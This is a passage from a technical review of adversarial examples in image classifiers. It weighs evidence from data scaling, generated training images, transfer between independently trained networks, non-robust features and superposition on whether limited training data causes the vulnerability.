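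Attack length and mean squared change are both valid measures, but they imply different baselines. If a network ignored the extra detail in a larger image, an attack would need the same mean squared change as before, and its length would grow 6.25-fold, from 0.15 to about 0.9 for CLIP. Against this baseline, which is closer to what people see, the networks did become more fragile. If images filled the cube evenly, as in the cube theorem, an attack of the same length would still suffice, and the mean squared change could fall 39-fold. The CLIP result lies between these two baselines. CLIP also resizes every image to 224×224 before processing it, so the larger images had more detail and gave the attacker more values to control, but the size of the network's input stayed the same.

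Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. They proved that in high dimensions a targeted attack needs little more distortion than an untargeted one if every label occupies a fixed share of the cube and class densities stay bounded. Their localization estimates contradict the density assumption. In experiments, the mean squared change for a targeted attack was on average 3.8 times that for an untargeted one on VegSeed at 64×64 and 2.3 times at 400×400. The ratio also fell on Food-30, but on ResynthDB it was 3.5 at the lowest resolution and 3.9 at the highest.

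The researchers leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from geometry, the images or the design of the networks. Estimation noise could also explain it. Every network for a given dataset used the same training pictures, so n stayed fixed while d grew 39-fold. The finite-sample claim predicts more fragility under these conditions, although pretraining on much larger datasets may have weakened this effect. Training on different numbers of pictures at each resolution could help separate the explanations.

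## Whether more training data removes adversarial examples

If estimation noise causes adversarial examples, robust error should fall as the training set grows. Experimental results differ between ordinary training, in which a network sees only unaltered images, and adversarial training.

### Ordinary training on growing datasets

Sun and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They trained networks on subsets of increasing size, each containing all the smaller ones. To go beyond the full dataset, they added images from a generator trained on it. They measured robustness as the share of correctly classified images that the network still classified correctly under attack.

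As the training data grew, robustness on all three datasets first fell and then rose, eventually to nearly 100%. It began to rise earliest on MNIST and latest on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues suggest that a small sample produces a simple boundary, that more data makes the boundary more complex and easier to attack, and that a very large amount brings it close to the oracle boundary.

The fall contradicts the simple prediction, and the rise has two weaknesses as evidence. One is that every training set larger than the original dataset contained generated images. The generator's output depends only on the original sample and on random numbers unrelated to the population, so the generated images hold no more information about the population than the sample did, however many there are. They may help a network use the sample better, but they cannot reduce the sampling fluctuation.

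The other weakness is that most of the attacks follow gradients, and the networks' gradients almost vanished as robustness rose. Sun and colleagues traced the vanishing gradients to the networks' growing confidence. They considered the robustness real because they had added no defence that could hide the gradients.

However, gradients can vanish without any defence or gain in robustness. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a score 12 higher than the other. Multiplying all its scores by ten raises the lead to 120. The gradient of the usual training loss is then too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so an attack that follows it leaves the input unchanged. The scaling doesn't change the predicted label of any input, so the decision boundary and the robust error stay the same. Ordinary training also tends to inflate scores once a network fits its data.

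One of the four attacks, by Carlini and Wagner, does not use the gradient of this loss. It also failed eventually, though it took more training data to stop it than the others. This is the best evidence for Sun and colleagues' reading. But in a separate experiment, they found that wider networks had smaller gradients and resisted the gradient attacks but not Carlini and Wagner's, and they concluded that the wider networks were not really robust. A simple check on the data experiment would have been to divide the scores by a constant before each attack, which changes no labels.

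RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. On this test, a network trained in the ordinary way on the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs has 94.8% standard accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

### Networks trained on web-scale collections

Bigger collections of real photographs do add information about the population. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It tested them against attacks that made visible changes, such as laying geometric patterns over a picture, pasting in objects or replacing a photograph with an artistic rendition.

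The average success rate of the attacks fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. The fitted line runs from about 36% for the smallest training set to 23% for the largest, and it would reach zero at about 4 × 10¹⁷ images. This slope probably overstates the effect of data, because the networks trained on more data also tended to be larger, and success rates fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in network size. The most resistant network, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection less than a hundredth the size of the largest training set. None of these attacks searches for the worst small perturbation, so the study provides little evidence about adversarial examples in the strict sense.

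Small perturbations still fool CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, 8,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. In the resolution experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, changes of about 0.001 per colour value fooled CLIP on most photographs of seeds.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found a related similarity between CLIP and ordinary networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They altered random noise until a network confidently classified it as a cat or some other class, then measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. Real cat photographs at CIFAR-10's resolution vary in about 10 dimensions by this measure. The images that CLIP classified as cats varied in about 2,650 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 250 for the most robust adversarially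 trained ones.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks are fragile because each class fills almost the whole input space. But their measure of how much space a class fills partly reflects the fragility itself. If a tiny change turns noise into a "cat", the result is still mostly noise, which varies in nearly every dimension. The comparison still shows that CLIP, after training on web-scale data, remained much closer to ordinary networks than to robust ones.

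Ordinary training has therefore not produced robustness to small perturbations at any scale for which there is reliable evidence. The finite-sample claim could still be true, since in the worst case the data needed may exceed what people could collect. But the evidence rules out the more hopeful version, in which a realistic increase in data would be enough.

### Adversarial training on part of a dataset

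More data has a much clearer effect on adversarial training. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks against a multi-step attack on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and reported the best result for each subset and attack size. Networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than on unaltered images. The pattern was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Standard accuracy there stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

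On MNIST, the network was about 90% accurate under attack on both training and test images. On CIFAR-10, it classified nearly all the training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images, although its standard accuracy was about 87%.

In 2018 this was strong evidence for the finite-sample claim, because it showed that the network was large enough to be robust on 50,000 photographs but failed to generalize that robustness to new ones. It did not show that the same network could be robust on the whole population of photographs, because a network can memorize 50,000 images and the inputs near them without being able to do the same for millions.

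### Unlabelled photographs

In the two-Gaussian model, almost none of the additional examples need labels. In the worked example with 10,000 dimensions, a classifier that has learned from one labelled example almost never errs on unaltered inputs, so it can label 15 more itself. The average of all 16 is then as robust as if every example had come with a label.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to photographs in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional images from a web collection, then adversarially trained a new network on these and the original CIFAR-10 images. RobustBench lists the new network's robust accuracy as 59.5% at ε = 8/255. For *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture without additional images and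 reached 54.6%. The two training recipes also differ in other ways, but the finite-sample claim predicts a gain of this kind.

### Generated images

Wang and colleagues replaced the web pictures with images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps. For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was trained only on the original training photographs. In the experiment below, they increased only the number of generated images, keeping the network and the number of training steps fixed. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

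| Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, best point in training | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 86.2% | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 200,000 | 89.7% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 10 million | 91.3% | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy on the test set peaked early and then fell by nine points, while the network kept improving on its training images. By the end, robust accuracy was almost 60 points higher on training images than on test images. Half a million generated images were enough to remove this overfitting.

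The gains almost stop after one million images, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited size. The length of training also matters. In 400 passes of 50,000 images each, 70% of them generated, a network trains on only 14 million generated images, fewer than the largest pools contain. With 20 million generated images and six times as many passes, the same architecture reached 67.3%, and a larger one with 50 million generated images reached 70.7%.

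Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues took this approach further in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They found that the previous best network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, was about one point more robust. Their best network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 300 million different generated images as well as the original photographs.

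The table shows how the results in RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 have changed. All these networks used adversarial training.

| Data in addition to the 50,000 photographs | Year | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Madry and colleagues) | 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 500,000 unlabelled pictures (Carmon and colleagues) | 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 100 million images from an earlier diffusion model | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
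| 50 million images from a better one (Wang and colleagues) | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| None (best result) | 2024 | 86.1% | 58.1% |

In April 2026, 73.7% was still the highest robust accuracy on the list to have held up under every known attack. The network that scored 75.3% in Bunzel's comparison drops to 73.1% under an attack adapted to its design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and as many training photographs as CIFAR-10, the highest robust accuracy was 42.7%, from a network that Wang and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images.

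More data has not removed the loss of standard accuracy either. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. This counts against Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness disappears with enough data, at least for the amounts researchers have tried.

### How generated images help without adding information

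A learner that already made the best possible use of the original photographs would gain nothing from images generated from them. Adding such images gives large gains, so adversarial training on the photographs alone must use them badly. Averaging also uses its data badly in the two-Gaussian model, where a better rule is far more robust with the same sample.

This is partly because a network can't easily memorize images it rarely sees twice. The generator must also capture something useful about the photographs, because the quality of its images matters. Researchers often measure quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one million generated images gave a robust accuracy of 57.8% when their FID was 35.5 and 63.4% when it was 1.8.

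A diffusion model combines the assumptions about how images vary that are built into its design with what it learns from the training sample. A classifier trained on its generated images draws on both. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images, and it still reached 71.7%.

Diffusion models may also improve robustness through more than the images they generate. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a diffusion model's internal representations are partly robust. Training a classifier to match these representations improved adversarial training beyond what the generated images achieved alone.

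Generated images can help much more when the generator has learned from additional real images. Wang and colleagues also tested TinyImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, where an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 21.6% without generated images. Adding one million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.4%, while using a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. The last two runs used different mixes of original and generated images, but the gap is large. This suggests that a shortage of real photographs does limit robustness, and that much of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from making better use of the existing photographs.

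### When more data makes a robust model less accurate

Two theoretical papers from 2020 seem to contradict the prediction that more data helps. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues proved that more data can widen the difference in standard performance between adversarially trained and ordinary models. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi showed that more data can also make the adversarially trained model worse in absolute terms, which can happen even in the two-Gaussian model.

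Suppose that there are 100 coordinates, each with a class average of +1 or −1 and noise of σ = 4. Training chooses weights between −1 and 1 to make the average score of the attacked training examples as high as possible. If zⱼ is coordinate j's average over the training examples, after multiplying each by its label, the quantity to maximize is

Σ (wⱼzⱼ − ε|wⱼ|).

The weight for each coordinate can be chosen separately. It should be 1 if zⱼ is above ε and −1 if zⱼ is below −ε. Between those values, the penalty for any non-zero weight exceeds its benefit, so the weight should be 0.

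Let every true class average be +1 for the positive class, and let ε = 1.5. Each sample average zⱼ is normally distributed around 1 with standard deviation 4/√n. In a small sample, many zⱼ are above 1.5 by chance and few are below −1.5, so the remaining weights mostly have the right sign. In a large sample, nearly all the zⱼ are close to 1, and the rule discards them.

| Training examples (n) | Standard error, ordinary training (ε = 0) | Standard error, adversarial training (ε = 1.5) |
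|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 30% |
| 16 | 5% | 9% |
| 64 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 37% |
| Unlimited | 0.6% | 50% |

More data harms standard accuracy here, not robustness. An attacker who can move each coordinate by 1.5 can make the two classes identical, so no classifier can have a robust error below 50%. With more data, the learned classifier reflects this limit and no longer separates the classes.

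With a weaker attacker, the gap widens and then closes as n grows. At ε = 0.5, the average score on unaltered inputs is lower than with ordinary training by 6% of the maximum at n = 16, 11% at n = 64 and 2% at n = 256. The averages settle at 1, well above the threshold, so enough data restores every weight.

These results therefore do not contradict the finite-sample claim, which concerns robust error. They also do not describe CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where clean and robust accuracy both rose as Wang and colleagues added data. Robust error itself can rise with n through a different mechanism, in which a model fits wrong labels exactly and the mislabelled points become denser as n grows.

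### How much of the gap is left

Training on Wang and colleagues' generated images raised a single architecture's robust accuracy from 54.6% to 67.3%, cutting robust error by 28%, when each version was trained for as long as was useful. Standard accuracy also rose, from 84.4% to 92.6%, so the gap between the two shrank only from 30 points to 25. Most of the improvement under attack came from the network getting better at recognizing images in general.

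Across all architectures, the best robust accuracy rises from 58.1% without additional data to 73.7% with it, a 37% reduction in robust error. This reduction includes the effects of larger networks and more computing power, so it is an upper estimate of what the data alone achieved.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula that helps to divide up the rest. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For their best generator, which has an FID of 1.65, the fitted loss under attack is

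L = 6.69/P^0.24 + 7.53/n^0.23 + 0.56,

where P is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. Robust accuracy is about 1.26 − 0.75L. If the generated images were perfect, with an FID of zero, the last term would be 0.48.

For the best network, which saw 500 million images counting repeats, the formula gives 73.7%, which is consistent with the measured result and 26.3 points short of 100%.

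| Source of the remaining robust error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Too few training images | 5.6 |
| Imperfect generated images | 6.1 |
| Too small a network | 4.4 |
| Error that remains without any of these limits | 10.2 |

Because the exponent on n is small, adding more images brings very slow progress. Doubling the number of images gains about 0.8 points, and a tenfold increase gains 2.3. Halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect images, matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

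Part of the last 10.2 points may not be the classifier's fault. In the labelling study of the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled this network, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. In about two-fifths of the invalid images, the attack had made the image look like a specific wrong class to most of the labellers. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. These figures are rough because the labellers were three members of the research team and GPT-4.

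On this accounting, limited and imperfect data explain up to 11.7 of the 26.3 missing points, or a little under half. The estimate for image quality is the least certain part. FID measures how closely generated images resemble the training photographs, not the population, so a generator that copied all 50,000 photographs would score almost perfectly while adding no new information. We therefore cannot use the formula to predict how robust a network would become with hundreds of millions of real, independent photographs of the ten classes. Training a network on such a dataset would test the finite-sample claim directly.

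## Whether perturbations carry over between independently trained models

An attack that exploits one network's estimation noise should fail on another network trained on a separate sample. Checking this tests the finite-sample claim more directly than adding data does.

### The prediction in numbers

In the two-Gaussian example with d = 10,000, σ = 4, n = 1 and ε = 0.4, the attacker moves each coordinate by 0.4 against the sign of the learned weight wᵢ. This lowers the model's own score by about 13,200, from a mean of 10,000. Now give the altered input to a second model, whose weights w′ = θ + σh′ come from a different training example. Its score falls by

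0.4 Σ sign(wᵢ)wᵢ′.

The noise h′ is independent of w, so its part of the sum has mean zero and a typical magnitude of about 160. The rest of the sum is 0.4 Σ sign(wᵢ)θᵢ. About 60% of the first model's weights have the right sign, so right signs outnumber wrong ones by about 1,970, and the second model's score falls by about 790. Its mean score is still about 9,200, and it almost never misclassifies an input.

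An attacker would need an ε of about 5 to bring the second model's mean score to zero this way, and a perturbation that large would also defeat a classifier that used θ itself. In this setting, then, a perturbation regularly carries over only if it moves the input towards the other class's true average.

With more data, attacks become weaker but carry over better, because more of each weight is signal:

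| Training examples per model (n) | Drop in the attacked model's score | Average drop in an independent model's score | Share that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,200 | 790 | 6% |
| 4 | 7,200 | 1,500 | 21% |
| 16 | 4,700 | 2,700 | 59% |
| 256 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |

The test works only if the models are trained on separate samples. The perturbation in the lower-bound proof of Schmidt and colleagues works against every learner trained on the same sample, even though it consists mostly of that sample's noise. In the example with n = 1, it lowers the mean score of the averaging rule from 10,000 to about zero, but it lowers the score of a model trained on another example by only about 590 points. Transfer between networks trained on the same data is therefore consistent with estimation noise, and most transfer experiments use such networks.

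### Networks trained on separate halves of a dataset

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two small networks with different architectures on one half, and trained a third on the other. For each network, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would make it misclassify each test image. They then gave the altered images to the other two networks, first as they were and then with each perturbation enlarged to a root-mean-square change of 0.1 per pixel.

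| Networks compared | Error, smallest perturbations (about 0.06 per pixel) | Error, enlarged perturbations (0.1 per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| Same half, different architectures | 6% and 26% | 96% and 98% |
| Different halves, same architecture | 6% and 8% | 27% and 43% |
| Different halves, different architectures | 5% and 8% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2–3% | 3% |

The smallest perturbations are a poor test of transfer because each one barely crosses its own network's boundary, so a slight difference in another network's boundary is enough to undo it. Enlarged perturbations are more informative. Across halves, they caused about eight to nineteen times as many errors as random noise did. Estimation noise alone should not produce so large a gap, so the networks must have learned some of the same weaknesses from the population. But the attacks worked at most half as well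 across halves as within one, and changing the training sample reduced transfer far more than changing the architecture did, which suggests that the population is not the only source.

The evidence from digits covers only three small networks and one dataset, but medical images show a similar dependence on the training sample. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), attacks on networks for eye, chest and tissue images were much less effective when the attacker's network had the same architecture as the target but was trained on a different subset of the data. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) also found weaker transfer between networks with no training images in common, but those networks were also trained on different classes, so the separate samples may not be the reason. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*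 (2026) links transfer to shared architecture, pretraining and training data, but it uses only one training run per detector.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 architectures and found that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transferred much more effectively than those made on ordinary ones. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), transfer was strong among adversarially trained networks, even across architectures, and weak elsewhere. The two-Gaussian table suggests that this happens because, when a network relies less on noise, an attacker must mainly exploit patterns that other networks also use. However, fooling robust networks takes larger perturbations, some of which may change what a picture shows.

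### Non-robust features and the relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues argue that perturbations transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the population. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every input in the worst allowed way. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it treats both kinds equally.

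Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and alter the image, by an l2 length of at most 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class. Spread evenly, this is a change of about 0.009 per colour value.
3. Label the altered image with its target class. To a person, most of the labels now look wrong.
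4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule that assigns each true class one particular wrong class. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal test images, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on normal test images, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
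| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new network's training data did not reliably pair a class's visible features with the right label, so the network must have learned to recognize the classes largely from the perturbations.

The result with random targets is weaker evidence against estimation noise than it seems, because the same experiment would succeed in the two-Gaussian model. If an attacker uses the weights learned from one example to push many new inputs by 0.4 towards random labels, the averages over the relabelled inputs approach 0.4·sign(w). A new classifier that uses these averages as its weights errs on fewer than one in a million normal inputs, since 60% of the signs are right. Yet 94% of the original attack's effect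 came from noise, so a new model can learn about the population from perturbations that owe very little of their strength to it.

The version with fixed targets is a stricter test. In the two-Gaussian model, it would pair every input with the wrong label, and the averages would approach 0.4·sign(w) − θ. The −θ term dominates, so the new classifier would misclassify nearly every normal input. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar point about the model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which altered inputs cannot stand in for the opposite class unless the attack is so strong that no robust classifier exists. On CIFAR-10, the fixed version still gave 43.7% accuracy, so the perturbations there contained predictive patterns strong enough to compete with the visible content of the images.

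To connect the experiment with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with fixed targets. The better an architecture then did on normal test images, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Their explanation predicts this if learning from the perturbations and being fooled by them both depend on picking up the same features.

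### Fragility with unlimited data

Their theoretical example also has two Gaussian classes, but the noise differs between directions and the learner knows the population exactly. Suppose the first coordinate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The most accurate classifier divides each mean by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 250. It misclassifies about one in 30 million inputs, but an attack of length 0.2 makes it misclassify nearly every input by reversing the sign of the second coordinate. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would misclassify 2.3% of inputs normally and 5.5% under the same attack.

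This fragility comes from a mismatch between the distance measure that suits the data and the one that limits the attacker, and none of it is estimation noise. Two learners with large independent samples would both arrive at weights close to 4 and 250, so an attack on one would work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the noise is equal in all directions.

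The example also complicates the idea of a true label. When an input's second coordinate is reversed, the best classifier for the population assigns the input to the other class. We call the attack consistent only because people, who see the first coordinate, would keep the original label. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a fundamentally human phenomenon.

### Perturbations that neither transfer nor teach

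In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that the same networks have another kind of weakness. He trained a target network and ten others with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. At each step, his attack changes the image to move the target network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the other ten at the true class. He then tested the altered images on a newly trained network that he had not used to make them.

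| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Gives the same wrong class in a new network | Accuracy on normal test images after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, l-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity, ε = 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard, l2, ε = 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, l2, ε = 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The last column shows the results of repeating the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, so it did worse than guessing. Almost every image therefore has a perturbation within the allowed size that exploits something peculiar to one network.

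These perturbations do not count as evidence for sampling fluctuation, because all the networks had the same training images and differed only in their random starting point and course of training. Nakkiran's attack therefore isolates weaknesses of a single training run, and may even avoid estimation noise that the ten helper networks share with the attacked network. His second example does involve the sample. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. The population has no pattern that a small perturbation could reverse, and a linear rule could withstand changes of 0.9. Yet a network that memorized 10,000 such images changed its answer on almost every test image at ε = 0.01.

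Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile function that agrees with it on every input in the population and differs only on inputs outside it. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features under the formal definition, so we learn nothing about a dataset from their existence. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is looser than they intend. They rely on the experiments instead, since a new network would not learn from such artificial functions.

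Ilyas et al. reply that they never claimed features explain all adversarial examples, and that removing the bugs would still leave networks vulnerable. They add that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between transfer and learning, because networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. His dataset fell on the trend line they had found across five architectures.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Relabelling with ordinary attacks gave 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones, while perturbations designed not to transfer gave 11.3% and 7.8%. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label, while 86% of the non-transferring ones went back to the correct label.

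### Features that depend on how a network learns

If non-robust features are real patterns in the data, we might expect other learning methods to use them too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one set of CIFAR-10 images containing mainly the features used by an ordinary classifier, and another containing mainly those used by an adversarially trained one. They then trained networks on each set with labels and with three label-free methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They scored each method by fitting a linear classifier to the network's learned representation and comparing its accuracy with that of the same method on the original images.

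Every training method kept at least 79% of its usual accuracy with the robust features, but the worst kept only 31% with the non-robust ones. On TinyImageNet, a model trained with labels kept 65% of its usual accuracy with non-robust features, while a diffusion model kept only 14%. Attacks also carried over well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

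This finding narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues, but it doesn't support estimation noise as the explanation. A faint pattern that predicts labels on new photographs is a property of the population, even if it is useful for nothing else, and a method that never sees labels has little reason to learn it. The experiment may also favour training with labels, because Li and colleagues extracted the features from a network trained that way. The finding does show that models trained on data from the same population can have different weaknesses.

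*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports useful non-robust features outside everyday photographs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones. It argues that non-robust features, which can help on average, mislead the ordinary networks on these images.

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They built images from the features of an adversarially trained network and used ordinary training to fit a new network to them. The new network was 48% accurate under l2 attacks of length 0.25, compared with 4% for ordinary training on the original photographs. In the version by Crawford and colleagues, the new network had 42.2% robust accuracy at ε = 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network had 61.6%. Li and colleagues take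 such gaps as a sign that the data are only part of the problem. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on the new network also affected other networks trained on the same images. They conclude that ordinary training had again extracted non-robust features, even from images built to exclude them.

### Superposition

Another explanation of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Normal inputs activate few features at once, so the overlaps cause little interference. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose overlaps with one target feature add up.

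Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced both the vulnerability and the superposition, which is the storage of more features than there are hidden units. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a second network could separate the activations into individual features. The second network did this better for more robust versions of the classifier. Images altered by a multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the classifier's last stage as normal images did.

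In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making models drop non-robust features. In synthetic data with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust ones. But the design of the data largely determined this result. The non-robust features were made 30 times weaker than the robust ones, and the attack's size depended on the whole input, which the robust features dominated, so the attack could completely overwhelm the non-robust features.

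*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of transfer. Each input contains numerical evidence for several classes, and the true class is the one with the largest total. An attack counts only if the true class stays the same, so every successful attack is a consistent attack. Attacks succeeded on a linear network with fewer hidden units than classes, but 1,000 attempts failed when the network had as many hidden units as classes. The vulnerability came from having too few hidden units, which more training examples would not fix.

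Pairs of networks trained from different random starting points arranged the class directions differently when the inputs were independent of one another, and only 5% of attacks carried over. When inputs for neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% carried over. For the finite-sample claim, the 5% result means that an attack's failure to transfer does not prove that estimation noise caused it, because two networks can learn from the same population and still store what they learn in different ways.

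The same theory may explain why, in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), pixel perturbations carried over between image classifiers but perturbations of the internal activations hardly did. Stevinson and colleagues proved that rotating all the internal directions together leaves the best attack on the input unchanged. The same change to the activations, however, would point in a different direction in the rotated network.

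In image classifiers, superposition in the last layer seems to matter mainly when the layer has few dimensions for representing the classes. Stevinson and colleagues used the angles between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the classes it did not target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when they forced ten classes into two dimensions, but 0.16 with ten dimensions. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised it to 0.79 without forcing the classes into fewer dimensions.

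### How much each account can claim

Crawford and colleagues estimated what share of successful attacks exploits weaknesses of a single training run. For each attacked network, they trained four more from different starting points and measured how much the perturbation changed the new networks' average output. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the difference in output between two normal images of the classes involved. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.1.

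| Attack size (l-infinity) | Ordinary training | Training for flat minima | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Weaknesses specific to one training run explain most successes of the weakest attacks on ordinary networks, though few of these attacks succeed. They explain almost none of the successes at the usual perturbation size of 8/255. Training for flat minima, where the weights can change slightly without raising the loss, removed many of these weaknesses. But the perturbation needed to change the other networks' predictions stayed at about 0.013 per colour value, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

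Non-robust features do not account for all of the other 99.8% at 8/255. The comparison networks were trained on the same images, so estimation noise from those images could count as a shared feature. Only networks trained on separate samples can distinguish the two, and the best figures for that still come from the MNIST halves. In that experiment, 96% to 98% of the enlarged perturbations fooled a network trained on the same half, and 22% to 50% fooled a network trained on the other half. As a rough estimate, patterns in the population can account for between a quarter and a half of the transferable attacks there, and sampling fluctuation for at most the rest.

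Even these shares are a simplification, because one perturbation can exploit both sources. In the two-Gaussian model with n = 16, 59% of an attack's effect carries over to the second model, but this is not enough to flip its answer. Counting only successful transfers would therefore give 0% and leave out the shared effect.

The transfer of adversarial perturbations between models gives little support to the concentration explanation. Fawzi and colleagues proved that some perturbations fool both of two accurate classifiers, but they did not prove that an attack designed for one classifier will find these shared perturbations. Transfer experiments test whether the perturbations found by such an attack also fool the other classifier.

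Superposition has no separate share alongside these because it describes how a network stores features, not where they come from. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot measure its contribution in real networks without a way to change superposition directly.

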